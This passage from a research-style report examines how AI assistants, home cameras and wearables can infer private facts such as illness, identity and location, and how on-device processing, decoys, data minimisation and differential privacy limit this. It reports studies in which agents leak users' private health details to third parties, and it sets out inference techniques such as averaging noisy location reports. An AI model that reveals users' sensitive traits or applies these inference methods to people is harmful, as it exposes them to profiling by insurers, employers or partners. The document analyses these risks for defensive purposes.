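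The researchers set seven tasks. Three were to classify the wearer's gender, race and age group, and four were to search a collection for a video of the same wearer, place or moment. The table gives the best results on the first set of clips, both for models used without further training and for models that the researchers trained further on labelled examples. The baseline is the most common answer for the classification tasks and a random pick for the search tasks.

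| Task | Baseline | Best model as it comes | Best model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race (three groups) | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Age (three groups) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Another clip by the same wearer | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| Outside video of the same wearer | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| A clip from the same place | Not given | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| Outside video of the same moment | 0.1% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

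The paper's abstract states that models can recover identity, scene, gender and race with 70% to 80% accuracy even without further training. The detailed results support this only for gender. Without further training, the best model found another clip by the same wearer about 5% of the time and a clip from the same place 29%. The high figures for identity and scene come from models trained on labelled videos. "Identity" here means matching two videos by the same wearer, not finding the wearer's name.

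The age result is hardly better than always giving the most common answer. The largest model, VideoLLaMA2 with 72 billion parameters, got age right for 80% of the first set of clips but only 33% of the clips filmed at home. This suggests that its success on the first set came largely from the mix of ages.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the wearers' gender, race and age by watching the videos filmed from outside. The scores therefore measure how often a model agreed with a stranger's impression of the wearer, which is sometimes wrong.

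A camera on a shelf or a front door shows the people themselves, which makes them much easier to classify than video from a camera they wear. In the clips filmed at home, the largest model identified gender correctly 92% of the time from video of the person, compared with 74% from the wearer's own camera. The higher accuracy matters more to a company that wants to sort visitors into groups than to a family, which already knows who lives there.

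### Searchable footage in Gemini for Home

The most important change in home cameras is probably that people no longer have to watch the footage. Gemini for Home is the version of Google's assistant for speakers, displays and cameras. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes how it turns video into text:

- It writes short and long descriptions of recorded events. Where an older camera would have reported an animal, Gemini might report a dog "barking and digging in garden".
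- If the microphone is on, descriptions can include certain sounds, such as footsteps, breaking glass, screaming or crying. They don't include speech.
- Every evening, a feature called Home Brief summarises what happened in the home that day.
- Users can search recorded video in ordinary language. One of Google's examples is "When did the dog walker come by?"

These features require the more expensive of two subscription plans and are available in 20 countries. In March 2026, Google (2026) added live video search, so subscribers can also ask about what is happening now. Kellen (2026) reports in *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* that Google still labelled Gemini for Home as early access in November. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* that Google plans to retire its older Assistant next summer, so more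 homes will probably get Gemini for Home.

The descriptions form a diary of the household, like the diary of stays that researchers write from a location trace. Suppose the doorbell camera describes the teacher carrying a pharmacy bag on most Tuesdays. A snooper who once would have had to watch months of video to notice this could now find the clips with a single search, and any language model could suggest an illness from the list.

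Google doesn't describe Gemini for Home as guessing at diagnoses, and researchers don't appear to have tested how accurate such guesses would be. In this case the guess would probably be wrong, because the medicine is her father's. The cameras make evidence easier to find, but they don't make it more reliable.

### Turning sensor readings into words

Wearables produce long lists of numbers, which have been harder for language models to use than text. A wristband that measures movement once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week. Written out as digits, they become thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads, and a pattern such as a gradual decline in activity is spread across all of them. Zhang, Pillai and colleagues (2025) argue in *MotionTeller* that earlier attempts to feed in readings as text broke up the signal's temporal structure.

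Language models were still weak at these inferences in early 2026. *HEARTS* (2026) tested them on 110 tasks using 16 health datasets. On the tasks about profiling the person behind the data, a naive baseline scored 0.45 and one of the reasoning models scored 0.55. Specialised programs scored 0.86, though that score covers only the tasks for which they were available.

One solution is to give the language model a sensor encoder, a separate neural network that turns the readings into a form the model can process. Zhang and colleagues did this in three steps:

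1. They took an encoder that had already learned common patterns from the movement data of more than 29,000 people.
2. They trained a small connecting network to convert the encoder's output into the same kind of internal representation that the language model uses for words.
3. They left the language model itself unchanged and had it write a summary of the person's day.

The system's summaries shared more words with the reference summaries than summaries that a model wrote from prompts alone. But GPT-4o had written the references from hourly averages, so the system learned to describe when people were active rather than to infer anything private about them.

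Another solution is to have ordinary code describe the readings. Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues (2026), in *TIMECAP*, wrote rules that find peaks, trends, sleep and exercise in phone and watch data and describe them in sentences. Other rules combine readings from several sensors, such as the heart rate, steps and distance for a particular walk. The researchers used the resulting captions, about seven million in all, to train small language models with sensor encoders.

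Agents can write code to analyze the data instead of reading every number. To check whether the teacher is more stressed on clinic days, an agent could write a few lines that calculate her average heart rate on clinic days and on other days, using only the minutes when she took no steps. The language model then interprets two averages instead of thousands of readings. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model still can't tell from the averages what caused any difference.

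On Tuesday at 13:40, the teacher's watch recorded a heart rate of 94 and no steps for 15 minutes, while her phone was at the clinic. A model could easily treat this as further evidence that she is a patient, when she was worrying in the waiting room. Combining two logs corrects a mistake like this only if one of them contains evidence against it, and here neither did.

### Which health conditions wearables reveal

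Language models have been tested directly on real people's wearable data, but not on real people's home logs. Rosenblattl and colleagues gave their models hourly readings from 19 types of phone and watch data, one week at a time, and averaged the predictions for each person. Participants had reported their own health through an app. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two models trained on captions, which did slightly better on average. As in the Shenzhen study, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

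| Trait | Share of people in the smaller group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 25% | 0.79 |
| High blood pressure | 32% | 0.70 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 3% | 0.68 |
| Employment | 24% | 0.66 |
| Coronary artery disease | 7% | 0.66 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 15% | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | 8% | 0.65 |
| A sleep diagnosis | 19% | 0.60 |

The model was not given labels for diabetes or the three heart conditions during its final training, so an adversary might not need data from patients with known diagnoses. All of these results are better than chance, but none is accurate enough for diagnosis. For example, from a single week of data, the model was right about diabetes for 68% of the samples, whereas always answering "no" would have been right for 89%.

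A weak signal can still be useful for choosing whom to target. Suppose an insurer ranks 1,000 people, about 82 of whom have diabetes, by their predicted risk of the disease and flags the top 100. If the scores of people with and without diabetes follow bell curves of equal width, a predictor with an AUC of 0.65 would correctly flag about 17 people and wrongly flag about 83. A random hundred would include about eight people with diabetes.

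Rosenblattl and colleagues describe their results as population-level patterns rather than reliable predictions about individuals, and warn about misuse by insurers and employers. Their participants were mostly white, male and American. The study doesn't compare the models with a guess based only on age and sex. Diabetes and heart disease are more common among older people, who also tend to move differently, so the models may have partly learned to recognise age.

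Specialised models can infer more from movement data alone. In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 18.2 million hours of wearable movement data from more than 115,000 people and tested them on disease prediction. The best AUCs were 0.81 for depression, 0.79 for diabetes and 0.75 for Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.60, 0.62 and 0.54 for the best models trained from scratch on each disease.

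These figures somewhat overstate what an adversary could achieve, because the best training method differed by disease and an adversary wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. For diabetes, the eight methods scored from 0.53 to 0.79. Still, depression is among the facts that people would least expect a wristband to reveal. None of these programs is a language model, but an assistant could run one as a tool and combine its score with a calendar or a diary. Any estimate of how much that combination would add is an extrapolation.

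### Children, guests and people who work in the home

A home log usually belongs to one or two adults but also describes everyone else. *Gemini for Home*, Google's post introducing the product, suggests asking "What time did the kids get home?" Google also lets subscribers trigger an automatic action when a camera detects children walking up to the door or a named person doing yard work.

The cameras recognise people by name using a library of familiar faces. McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, reports that in June Google began offering subscribers to its advanced plan recognition based on clothing and other signals when a face isn't visible. This makes it harder to avoid recognition by looking away from the camera, and may also produce new mistakes, such as confusing two sisters who share a coat.

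The same update opened the voice assistant to the whole family, including children. Parents can filter content, limit screen time and set quiet periods for children and guests, but these settings don't control what a camera records about them. Only adults with administrator rights in the app can use the camera features. A teenager, a lodger or a nanny may therefore appear in hundreds of searchable descriptions without being able to search or read them.

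For people who work in the home, the descriptions can be used as a timesheet that nobody agreed to. Suppose a cleaner who is due to work for three hours arrives at 09:02, goes out the front door at 11:40 to wash the bins, comes back through a side gate that has no camera, and leaves by that gate at noon. The front-door camera records only her arrival and her 11:40 exit, so her employer concludes that she left 22 minutes early. The inference is wrong even though the descriptions are accurate, and she would have trouble disputing it without access to the log.

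Someone in the household already knows whose data they are looking at and needs much less technical skill than the other adversaries. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* explains that users can tell the assistant which days they work at the office and later ask whether any packages arrived while they were at work. A jealous partner could use the same feature to ask whether anyone visited.

Researchers don't appear to have measured how accurately people can use such an assistant to infer things about their relatives, guests or employees. The assistant may be quite accurate at finding a clip of someone at the door, but any explanation of the clip is much less certain. On the Tuesday of her father's treatment, the teacher's kitchen speaker recorded a second voice at 19:02. That entry alone was not enough for the system or a suspicious partner to determine whether the voice came from a lover,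 her father or the radio.

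## Does processing data on the device, or sending less of it, prevent inference?

On-device processing keeps raw logs off a company's servers. This protects people from some adversaries and does nothing about others.

| Adversary | What changes when the model runs on the device | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's operator | It no longer needs to receive the logs | Its software still reads them, draws inferences and can report the results |
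| A court | It can't get logs from an operator that has none | It can still order someone to hand over the device |
| A thief | There is no server copy of everyone's logs to steal | A stolen device holds its owner's log and any profile the model has written |
| An app | Nothing | It can read and upload data from any sensor the owner has allowed |
| A data buyer | Nothing, unless the assistant was supplying the broker | Other apps still supply traces |
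| Someone in the household | Nothing | They still have the shared screens, the history and the assistant's answers |
| Anyone the assistant writes to | Nothing | They can still draw conclusions from its messages |

The main benefit of keeping data on the device is that there is no central store to breach, sell or subpoena. The Gravy Analytics breach was so large because one company held many people's traces. If each phone keeps its own log, a thief has to get the logs from one phone at a time.

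But a phone can make these inferences too. If the teacher's phone turned her stay points into a diary and used it to infer why she made those visits, it could produce the same false inference that she has cancer. If a kitchen display then suggested a support group, it would reveal that inference to everyone in the room.

The phrase "processed on your device" also leaves open where the result goes. An app could read a week of coordinates on the phone and upload only the word "oncology", which is far less data than the coordinates but more sensitive. What leaves the phone matters more to the teacher than where the model runs.

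### Are small models good enough to replace the cloud?

A phone can only run a small model. *HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on eight health tasks. The models guessed things like the wearer's stress, fatigue or depression score from readings such as steps, resting heart rate and sleep, usually covering two weeks.

Without further training, the small models were right about fatigue 52% of the time on average, compared with 42% for twelve larger models. Several weak medical models, one of which scored zero, lowered the larger models' average. GPT-4 scored 72%, higher than any small model. The small models averaged 16% at recognising which of six activities someone was doing, about the same as random guessing.

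Training on labelled examples helped with some tasks. The small models' average error in estimating calories burned fell from 143 to 8, compared with 42 for two larger models that were also given further training. On fatigue, however, the small models averaged 46% accuracy and the larger ones 52%. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a win for the small models, treating the lower accuracy as better.

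They also found that some small models gave only the most common answers. Three of the trained models scored exactly 62.2% on fatigue, probably because they gave nearly everyone the same answer. Such a model protects privacy quite well, but only because it has learned nothing about its user.

Rosenblattl, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *PocketTSLM*, got better results on a narrower task by giving a 1-billion-parameter model a sensor encoder. Written out as text, each reading costs three tokens, whereas the encoder turns every four readings into one token. For ten seconds of a heart signal, recorded as 1,000 readings on each of 12 channels, the difference is:

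as text: 12 × 1,000 × 3 = 36,000 tokens

with the encoder: 12 × 1,000 / 4 = 3,000 tokens

The text version doesn't fit on the phone. The encoded version does, and it runs without sending any health data over the network.

The version on the phone identified the stage of sleep correctly in 17 of 20 half-minute recordings of brain waves. The original on a computer also got 17 right and made the same three mistakes. Twenty recordings are too few to estimate accuracy closely, but the original scored 81% on the full test in earlier work. The 20 clips were research recordings, and an ordinary watch doesn't measure brain waves.

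The table shows what the two studies needed from a phone. The times for PocketTSLM run only until the first word of the answer.

| Model | Phone | Input | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | iPhone 15 Pro Max | Two weeks of daily readings | 1.8 s | 5.2 GB |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | iPhone 15 Pro Max | Two weeks of daily readings | 7.6 s | 6.5 GB |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | iPhone 15 Pro Max | Two weeks of daily readings | 57 s | 7.2 GB |
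| PocketTSLM (1 billion) | iPhone Air | 30 seconds of brain waves | 3.0 s | 4.1 GB |
| PocketTSLM (1 billion) | iPhone Air | 10 seconds of heart signal | 11.6 s | 4.5 GB |

The iPhone 15 Pro Max has 8 GB of memory. The memory figures for this phone probably include other software, since TinyLlama, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up little more than half a gigabyte. Heat may also be a problem, since the iPhone Air's own temperature reading reached the "serious" level during the brain-wave tests.

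Small models therefore seem good enough for fixed tasks such as sorting sleep into stages. Neither study tested the open-ended questions people ask an assistant, which need more general knowledge. Designers have mostly tried to handle such questions by combining a local model with a larger one in the cloud.

### Hiding a request among decoys

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, built a home assistant called HomeLLaMA that answers locally and uses the cloud only with the user's permission. It works as follows:

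1. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained further on 14,000 example commands, proposes a plan such as dimming the lights and starting the music.
2. The user accepts the plan, asks for changes or rejects it. After a rejection, the assistant asks whether it may consult GPT-4.
3. If the user agrees, the local model rewrites the command without names or other personal details. It also invents some unrelated commands as decoys and shuffles them all together.
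4. GPT-4 answers every command without being told which is real.
5. The local model picks out the right answer and adapts it to the devices in the home.

The list of devices and the user's profile never leave the house. The system needs less than 16 GB of graphics memory. A good gaming computer has enough to run it, but a typical home hub doesn't.

To measure the loss of usefulness, the researchers compared the devices in each plan with a list that people had drawn up. The score is the number of correct devices minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of devices in the plan. Without help from the cloud, HomeLLaMA scored between 0.51 and 0.55 out of 1, which was about as good as an assistant using GPT-3.5, better than other local systems, and worse than the assistants using GPT-4. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so a plan that named one correct lamp and nothing else would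 score 1. This is a serious flaw, because Huang and colleagues had found that small models' main weakness was failing to identify relevant devices.

To measure leakage, the researchers asked GPT-4 to act as a curious cloud provider and pick the real command out of each batch. Without decoys, it would always succeed. With 2, 4, 9 or 19 decoys, a blind guess would succeed 33%, 20%, 10% or 5% of the time. They report that decoys cut GPT-4's success rate far below 100%, and that it fell further with more decoys or when a stronger local model wrote them. Seeing more batches didn't help the attacker.

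That last result may not hold in a real home, because the test commands came from a general collection, not from one household's routine. Suppose the teacher asks for help with the same clinic-day routine every Tuesday, and the assistant hides the request among nine decoys on different topics chosen at random from 50. Each decoy topic has an 18% chance of appearing in a given week, and about a 0.1% chance of appearing four weeks in a row (0.18^4). After four weeks, the only topic that has appeared every Tuesday is almost certainly the real one. Reusing the same decoys each week would fix this, but the assistant would have to remember them.

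Decoy requests also don't hide when someone asks, or from which account. HomeLLaMA protects people better by seldom sending requests to the cloud. In a trial with ten people, its cloud requests fell almost to zero by the fiftieth conversation as it learned their preferences. The trial ran on a laboratory computer, so people in real homes may make more unexpected requests.

### Sending answers instead of readings

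Data minimisation means using or sharing only the data that a task requires. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, apply it to agents that answer questions about data from a watch. Normally an agent either receives the whole record or gets tools that can fetch any part of it. AskWearables puts a program between the agent and the record:

1. The agent asks a question in ordinary language, such as how many steps the user took last week.
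2. A language model turns the question into a structured query. It sees the question and a list of 15 available measurements, but no data.
3. Ordinary code checks the query against the permission that the user gave this agent for this purpose. It then chooses the least detailed of four kinds of answer that will do: a yes or no, a comparison with the user's normal range, a number, or the raw readings.
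4. Other code calculates the answer and sends it with any warnings, for example that three days are missing.

If the teacher let a scheduling assistant see only how her sleep compared with her usual amount, the assistant could learn that she had slept less than usual on Monday night, but not that she had slept for 5 hours and 50 minutes or what her heart rate was at the clinic.

The researchers tested AskWearables with nine models on 100 questions about ten simulated people. A model given the whole 45-day record received a median of 11,630 characters of health data per question, 12.5 times the 934 that AskWearables sent. But the unrestricted tools sent only 666, because models usually fetched just what they needed. AskWearables' advantage over these tools is that it limits what a misbehaving agent could fetch.

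The models answered 97% of the questions correctly with AskWearables, compared with 83% when they had the whole record. The gain is about half as large without the runs that reached a length limit and a question whose correct answer depended on the system's own definition of a trend. The weaker models gained most.

Models were less accurate with AskWearables on PHIA, an existing set of questions about wearable data. They correctly answered 50% of the questions the system could handle, compared with 56% when they had the whole record. The strongest models lost the most, with GPT-6.2 Astra falling from 65% to 45% and Claude Fable 5.2 from 67% to 52%. One common cause was that the system answered "yes" when asked how many days met some condition. After Kodathala and colleagues corrected this and improved the instructions, six open-weight models scored 55% on new questions with either method.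 When scored against the benchmark's own answers, which define some terms differently, AskWearables was still behind, at 40% compared with 47% for the whole record.

In tests designed to tempt the agent into revealing too much, such as writing to a manager about the user's poor sleep, models leaked a private figure in 55.0% of runs with the whole record and 23.7% with the tools. With AskWearables, they did so in one run of 300 (0.3%), and the model had invented that figure. The permissions in these tests withheld every figure that counted as a leak, so the result mainly shows that the code enforced the permissions. Even with the whole record, the three frontier models leaked only once in 60 runs, so almost all of the benefit was for weaker models.

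An agent can also combine small answers to work out a precise figure. Suppose it may ask only yes-or-no questions about whether the teacher slept for less than a given time. If she slept for between 2 and 10 hours, each answer can halve the range, so nine questions are enough to find the length of her sleep to the minute (480 minutes / 2^9 is less than one minute). AskWearables can limit how many answers an agent receives per day, but the study didn't test the limit. The usual mathematical remedy is to add noise to the answers.

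It also matters which data remain after minimisation. To tell the teacher when to leave for work, an assistant could keep her home, her workplace and her usual departure time, and delete the rest of her 2,016 weekly points. This would help by removing the clinic, but Golle and Partridge found that home and workplace together are unique for most American workers at the level of a city block. It would be better to calculate the departure time on the phone and share only "07:35".

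### Secure processing in the cloud

Some requests are too demanding for the model on an iPhone and need the actual data sent to a larger one. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for these requests in 2024. According to Apple's published design, the phone asks each server for proof of the software it is running, signed by a key in the server's hardware. The phone checks the proof against a public log of approved software and encrypts the request so that only servers that match can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The server keeps the request only until it has answered, and Apple's staff cannot log in and look at it.

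Outsiders can check part of this. Apple publishes the software its servers run, the source code of some security components, and a tool for testing the software on a Mac. It also offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. Researchers can look for code that stores or leaks requests, and check that phones don't send requests to servers whose software isn't in Apple's public log. They can't inspect the chips in Apple's data centres, so they have to trust that the hardware signs accurate proofs of which software is running. An undiscovered flaw in the published software would also weaken the guarantee.

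This is still much more than outsiders can verify about an ordinary cloud service. When Google says it keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, users can't check. Secure processing should also reduce usefulness very little, since the large model sees the full request. For the same reason, it doesn't limit what the model infers, and the answer sent back to the phone can contain any guess the model has made. So, as with on-device processing, the benefits are that Apple can't easily read the data and there is no lasting store to steal.

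### What an assistant's messages and memory reveal

All these designs control who sees the data before the model uses them. But an assistant's messages can reveal private facts wherever the model runs. *InferPriv* measured this with ten invented people and ten sensitive facts, including diabetes, pregnancy, religion and money troubles. The assistant had records of one of these facts in its memory and replied to a routine request, such as a question about a hotel booking. Another model then read only the reply and made three guesses about the sender.

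The test covered only cases where the reply didn't need to reflect the sensitive fact. In the table, "stated" means the reply named the fact, and "inferred" means one of the three guesses was right. The inferred figures exclude guesses that would have been right anyway, which the researchers estimated from replies written without the sensitive records.

| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Inferred, ordinary instructions | Stated, told to protect privacy | Inferred, told to protect privacy |
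|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The models revealed private information about users through details meant to be helpful. They asked hotels for a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medicine, requested food without garlic or onion for someone with irritable bowel syndrome, or mentioned that the user had to be back before sundown on Friday. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol to reason for longer didn't reliably reduce these disclosures. Removing the name of the condition from its memory didn't either, because a list of insulin supplies suggests diabetes just as clearly.

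These rates are higher than the risk from a single message. The researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the private fact, whereas a real assistant would send one. The reader was also a model instructed to look for private facts. A colleague who already wonders about someone's health is a more realistic worry than a hotel receptionist, who may not care.

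An assistant can often meet the same need while revealing less. It can ask whether the rooms have fridges without mentioning medicine, or decline a Tuesday meeting on the teacher's behalf without adding that Fridays are also impossible until the treatment ends. *InferPriv* suggests giving the model that writes the reply only the memories the task requires, and asking the user before sending anything revealing, but the study didn't test either idea.

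Memory also affects what people tell the assistant. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with traits taken from US census records, each of whom had 80 conversations with an assistant. The assistant summarised every conversation, and in one of two versions it could read the earlier summaries while talking to the user. A model then read all the summaries and guessed 24 traits.

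Averaged over four models, 59.3% of the guesses were right when the assistant had used its memory and 53.3% when it hadn't. Half of the traits have four or fewer possible values, so many of these guesses would be right by chance. The six-point difference is more informative than either percentage, and it generally grew with the number of conversations. But most of the leakage came from keeping the summaries at all.

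The difference arises because an assistant that mentions what it remembers can prompt the user to disclose more, which it then also remembers. Suppose the teacher asks for a recipe for someone with a poor appetite, and the assistant's summary records that her father is ill. A week later, the assistant suggests soft meals for him during his treatment. She mentions that he is down to one session a week, and that goes into the next summary. In the simulations, 38% of replies from assistants with memory brought up a value from an earlier conversation in this way. When the researchers removed these mentions, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as expected from the effect on the user's next message.

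Users had no good way to respond to the model's guesses. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the truth, and an uncorrected one tends to stay in the record. Refusing to answer also revealed information, because simulated users refused more often when the truth was sensitive. For example, after someone declined to discuss health insurance, the model's next guess shifted towards "uninsured", which made it more accurate for people without insurance and less accurate for people who had it.

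A small trial with eight real people had a similar result. They were told not to state any of eight traits, yet after 30 conversations the model had correctly inferred three to six of these traits for each person. For every participant, it inferred more traits when the assistant could use its memory.

The most effective remedy was a short instruction not to mention or assume personal traits unless the user brought them up. It reduced leakage to about the level of an assistant without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality that memory gave. Rewriting the user's messages or the stored summaries to remove clues to those traits made the assistant noticeably worse. Running the assistant locally would not prevent this leakage, and it would leave a record on the device that a thief or a partner could read. HomeLLaMA's user profiles are a record of this kind.

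### What encrypted traffic reveals

When an agent does use the cloud, an internet provider can see the timing and volume of its encrypted traffic, as it can with smart home devices. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that timing and volume are often enough to identify the agent. For example, an agent that generates pictures sends a short text, pauses and then sends a large burst of data, while one that searches the web sends a burst when it retrieves pages and another when it summarises them.

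A program trained on such patterns identified which of 50 agents someone was using with an F1 of 0.87. The researchers then used the mix of agents to guess which of 12 occupation groups a person belonged to. One of the program's three guesses was right 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations that use language models heavily, and 58.9% of the time for simulated users across all occupations. For 49 real people, based on the agents they preferred to use, the figure was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time, though always naming the three largest groups might do better.

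An agent that runs entirely on the phone produces no such traffic with a model provider, which is one of the clearer advantages of local processing. It still produces some when it searches the web or contacts a clinic's booking system. For cloud agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy traffic, as has already been tried in smart homes, or sending real data in regular batches, which can slow the agent down.

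### Attackers can use local models too

Better small models also help attackers who want to avoid a provider's logs and filters. In Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin's simulations, Qwen3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, inferred 56% of traits correctly, the same as the commercial GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek V4 Flash, also open-weight, reached 60%, and the best commercial model reached 65%. Each model read summaries it had written itself, so the comparison isn't strict, but the results suggest that an attacker wouldn't lose much accuracy by avoiding commercial services.

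This isn't a strong argument against on-device processing, because an attacker can download an open model whether or not the teacher's phone runs one.

However, processing data on the device reduces oversight. A provider that sees requests can notice an account profiling hundreds of strangers, or a model whose answers have started to go wrong. Rosenblattl and colleagues point out that a purely local system would need another way to monitor its performance, such as privacy-preserving reports or on-device audits. Nobody would be watching for misuse either, such as a partner who knows the phone's passcode asking its assistant where the owner goes on Tuesdays.

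An attacker with a local model still needs the data, so deletion remains useful however good the models become. If the teacher's phone discards raw positions after a week, someone who steals it in June can't use them to reconstruct her visits to the clinic in March. The thief may still find the visits in her calendar, the assistant's summaries or a map app's history, so each of these would need its own retention limit.

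## Does differential privacy protect location and sensor logs?

Deleting logs protects people when nobody needs the data, but city planners, carmakers and researchers often have good reasons to study how people move. Differential privacy is the main method for letting them do so without exposing individuals. It adds random noise to limit how much one person's data can change what is released.

### What epsilon limits

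Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M is differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Suppose that D contains the teacher's record and D′ doesn't. The procedure must be nearly as likely to release any given result from D′ as from D. ε (epsilon) determines how close the two probabilities must be, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero, ε also caps how far a release can shift someone's beliefs. The table shows the cap for an adversary who starts 50% sure that her record is in the data.

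| ε | Largest allowed ratio (e^ε) | Highest certainty the adversary can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Buchholz and colleagues describe an ε of 1 or less as strong and anything up to 10 as realistic. At an ε of 10, an attacker won't necessarily become certain of anything, because real attacks often fall well short of the limit that differential privacy sets. But people's privacy then depends on the attacks being weak, because the mathematical guarantee rules out very little.

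### Who adds the noise

Suppose a carmaker wants to know how many of 10,000 cars crossed a certain bridge on Tuesday, and the true number is 1,200. If drivers trust the company, every car sends its true answer and the company adds noise to the total before publishing it. With an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the published figure might be 1,201.

If drivers don't trust the company, each car can add the noise before sending anything, an approach known as local differential privacy. With an ε of 1, a car gives its true answer 73.1% of the time and the opposite answer 26.9% of the time, so a "yes" from the teacher's car proves little. The company receives about 3,244 yeses. It knows how often the cars lie, so it can estimate the true number:

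(3,244 − 0.269 × 10,000) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 1,200

This estimate is typically off by about 96 cars, nearly 70 times the error of the trusted version. With a million cars and 120,000 crossings, it would be off by about 960, less than 1% of the crossings. Local noise therefore suits companies with very large numbers of users. Unlike the trusted version, it also protects people from the company, from thieves who break into its servers and from courts.

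### One record or a whole history

Differential privacy protects one record, and the publisher decides what counts as a record. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos et al., 2026) lists four options, from weakest to strongest: a single location, a window of several locations, a whole trajectory, or everything that one person contributed. The same ε can therefore give very different levels of protection in two products.

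Suppose the carmaker publishes the bridge count every day at an ε of 1. By the simplest rule, the losses add up, so a driver who crosses daily has an ε of 365 after a year. Sharper rules give smaller totals, but these also grow. Keeping the year's total at 1 under the simple rule would require a daily ε of 1/365, which would raise the noise to about 516 cars on a count of 1,200. If the company instead published only a monthly count of cars that crossed at least once, the noise would be about 17 cars for the same yearly total.

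Location statistics often count people in a city by place and hour, so one person appears in many of the counts. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024), which deals with such counts, notes that a person's risk rises with the number of observations released about them. A detailed table of movements therefore needs far more noise than a single total.

### Blurring a single location

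People who ask an app for nearby restaurants need to send a location, not a count. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) adapted differential privacy to this case. A method M satisfies it if, for any two true locations x and x′ and any set S of possible reported points:

|ln(Pr[M(x) in S] / Pr[M(x′) in S])| ≤ ε × distance(x, x′)

Nearby places must therefore produce similar reports, while distant places may produce very different ones. The reported point may make the city obvious even if it doesn't reveal the street. Here ε is measured per metre, so it can't be compared with the ε in the table above.

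The usual method is planar Laplace noise. According to *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020), the probability density of reporting a point z when the true location is x is:

(ε² / 2π) × e^(−ε × distance(x, z))

The phone reports a point in a random direction from the true location, at a random distance that averages 2/ε. Suppose the teacher's phone uses an ε of ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre. The reported point is then about 290 metres from her on average, and about one point in twenty is more than 680 metres away. Any given point is at most four times as likely to be reported from one place as from another 200 metres away. An adversary who thought she was equally likely to be at the clinic or at a café 200 metres away could therefore be at most 80% sure of either after one report.

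### A hundred nights at home

Now suppose that the phone reports her home on 100 nights and draws fresh noise each time. The errors point in different directions, so they mostly cancel when someone averages the reports. The root mean square error of a single report is √6/ε, about 353 metres. For the average of 100 reports it is:

353 / √100 ≈ 35 metres

A more efficient calculation than the plain average would reduce this error to about 29 metres. Krumm's best rule typically missed by more than that, even with unblurred GPS positions. After a hundred nights, the noise would therefore hardly protect her home address.

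The formal guarantee also weakens with each report. The limit on the ratio between places 200 metres apart rises from 4 to 16 after two reports, to more than a million after ten, and to about 10^60 after 100. The phone could keep the limit at 4 over all 100 nights by using a hundredth of the ε each night, but each reported point would then be about 29 kilometres from her home on average.

A better solution is to draw one noisy point for her home, store it and send it every night. An adversary then learns no more about the location from 100 reports than from one. Several problems remain:

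- The repeated point shows when she is at home and when she is away.
- The point works as a pseudonym, because nobody else's phone will report the same random coordinates. Two companies could use it to link their records about her unless the phone rounds it to a coarse grid.
- The phone needs a separate stored point for every place she visits regularly. Whatever the point for the clinic, an adversary could see that she goes there on Tuesdays and Fridays for 105 minutes.
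- The phone must recognise that it is at home even though its measured position varies by several metres. If it sometimes treats her garden as a new place, it sends a second noisy point for almost the same location.

### What a map and a profile add

One report can reveal more than its noise suggests, because an adversary can discount places where people spend little time, such as lakes and the middle of motorways. Schneider, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Can Knowledge of Demographics and Privacy Parameters Break Location Privacy?*, tested how much an adversary gains from knowing where people tend to spend time. Their attack draws a circle around the reported point and looks up the places inside it on a public map. It weights each place by how often people spend time at places of that kind and by how likely the noise formula is to turn its location into the reported point, then picks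 the likeliest place.

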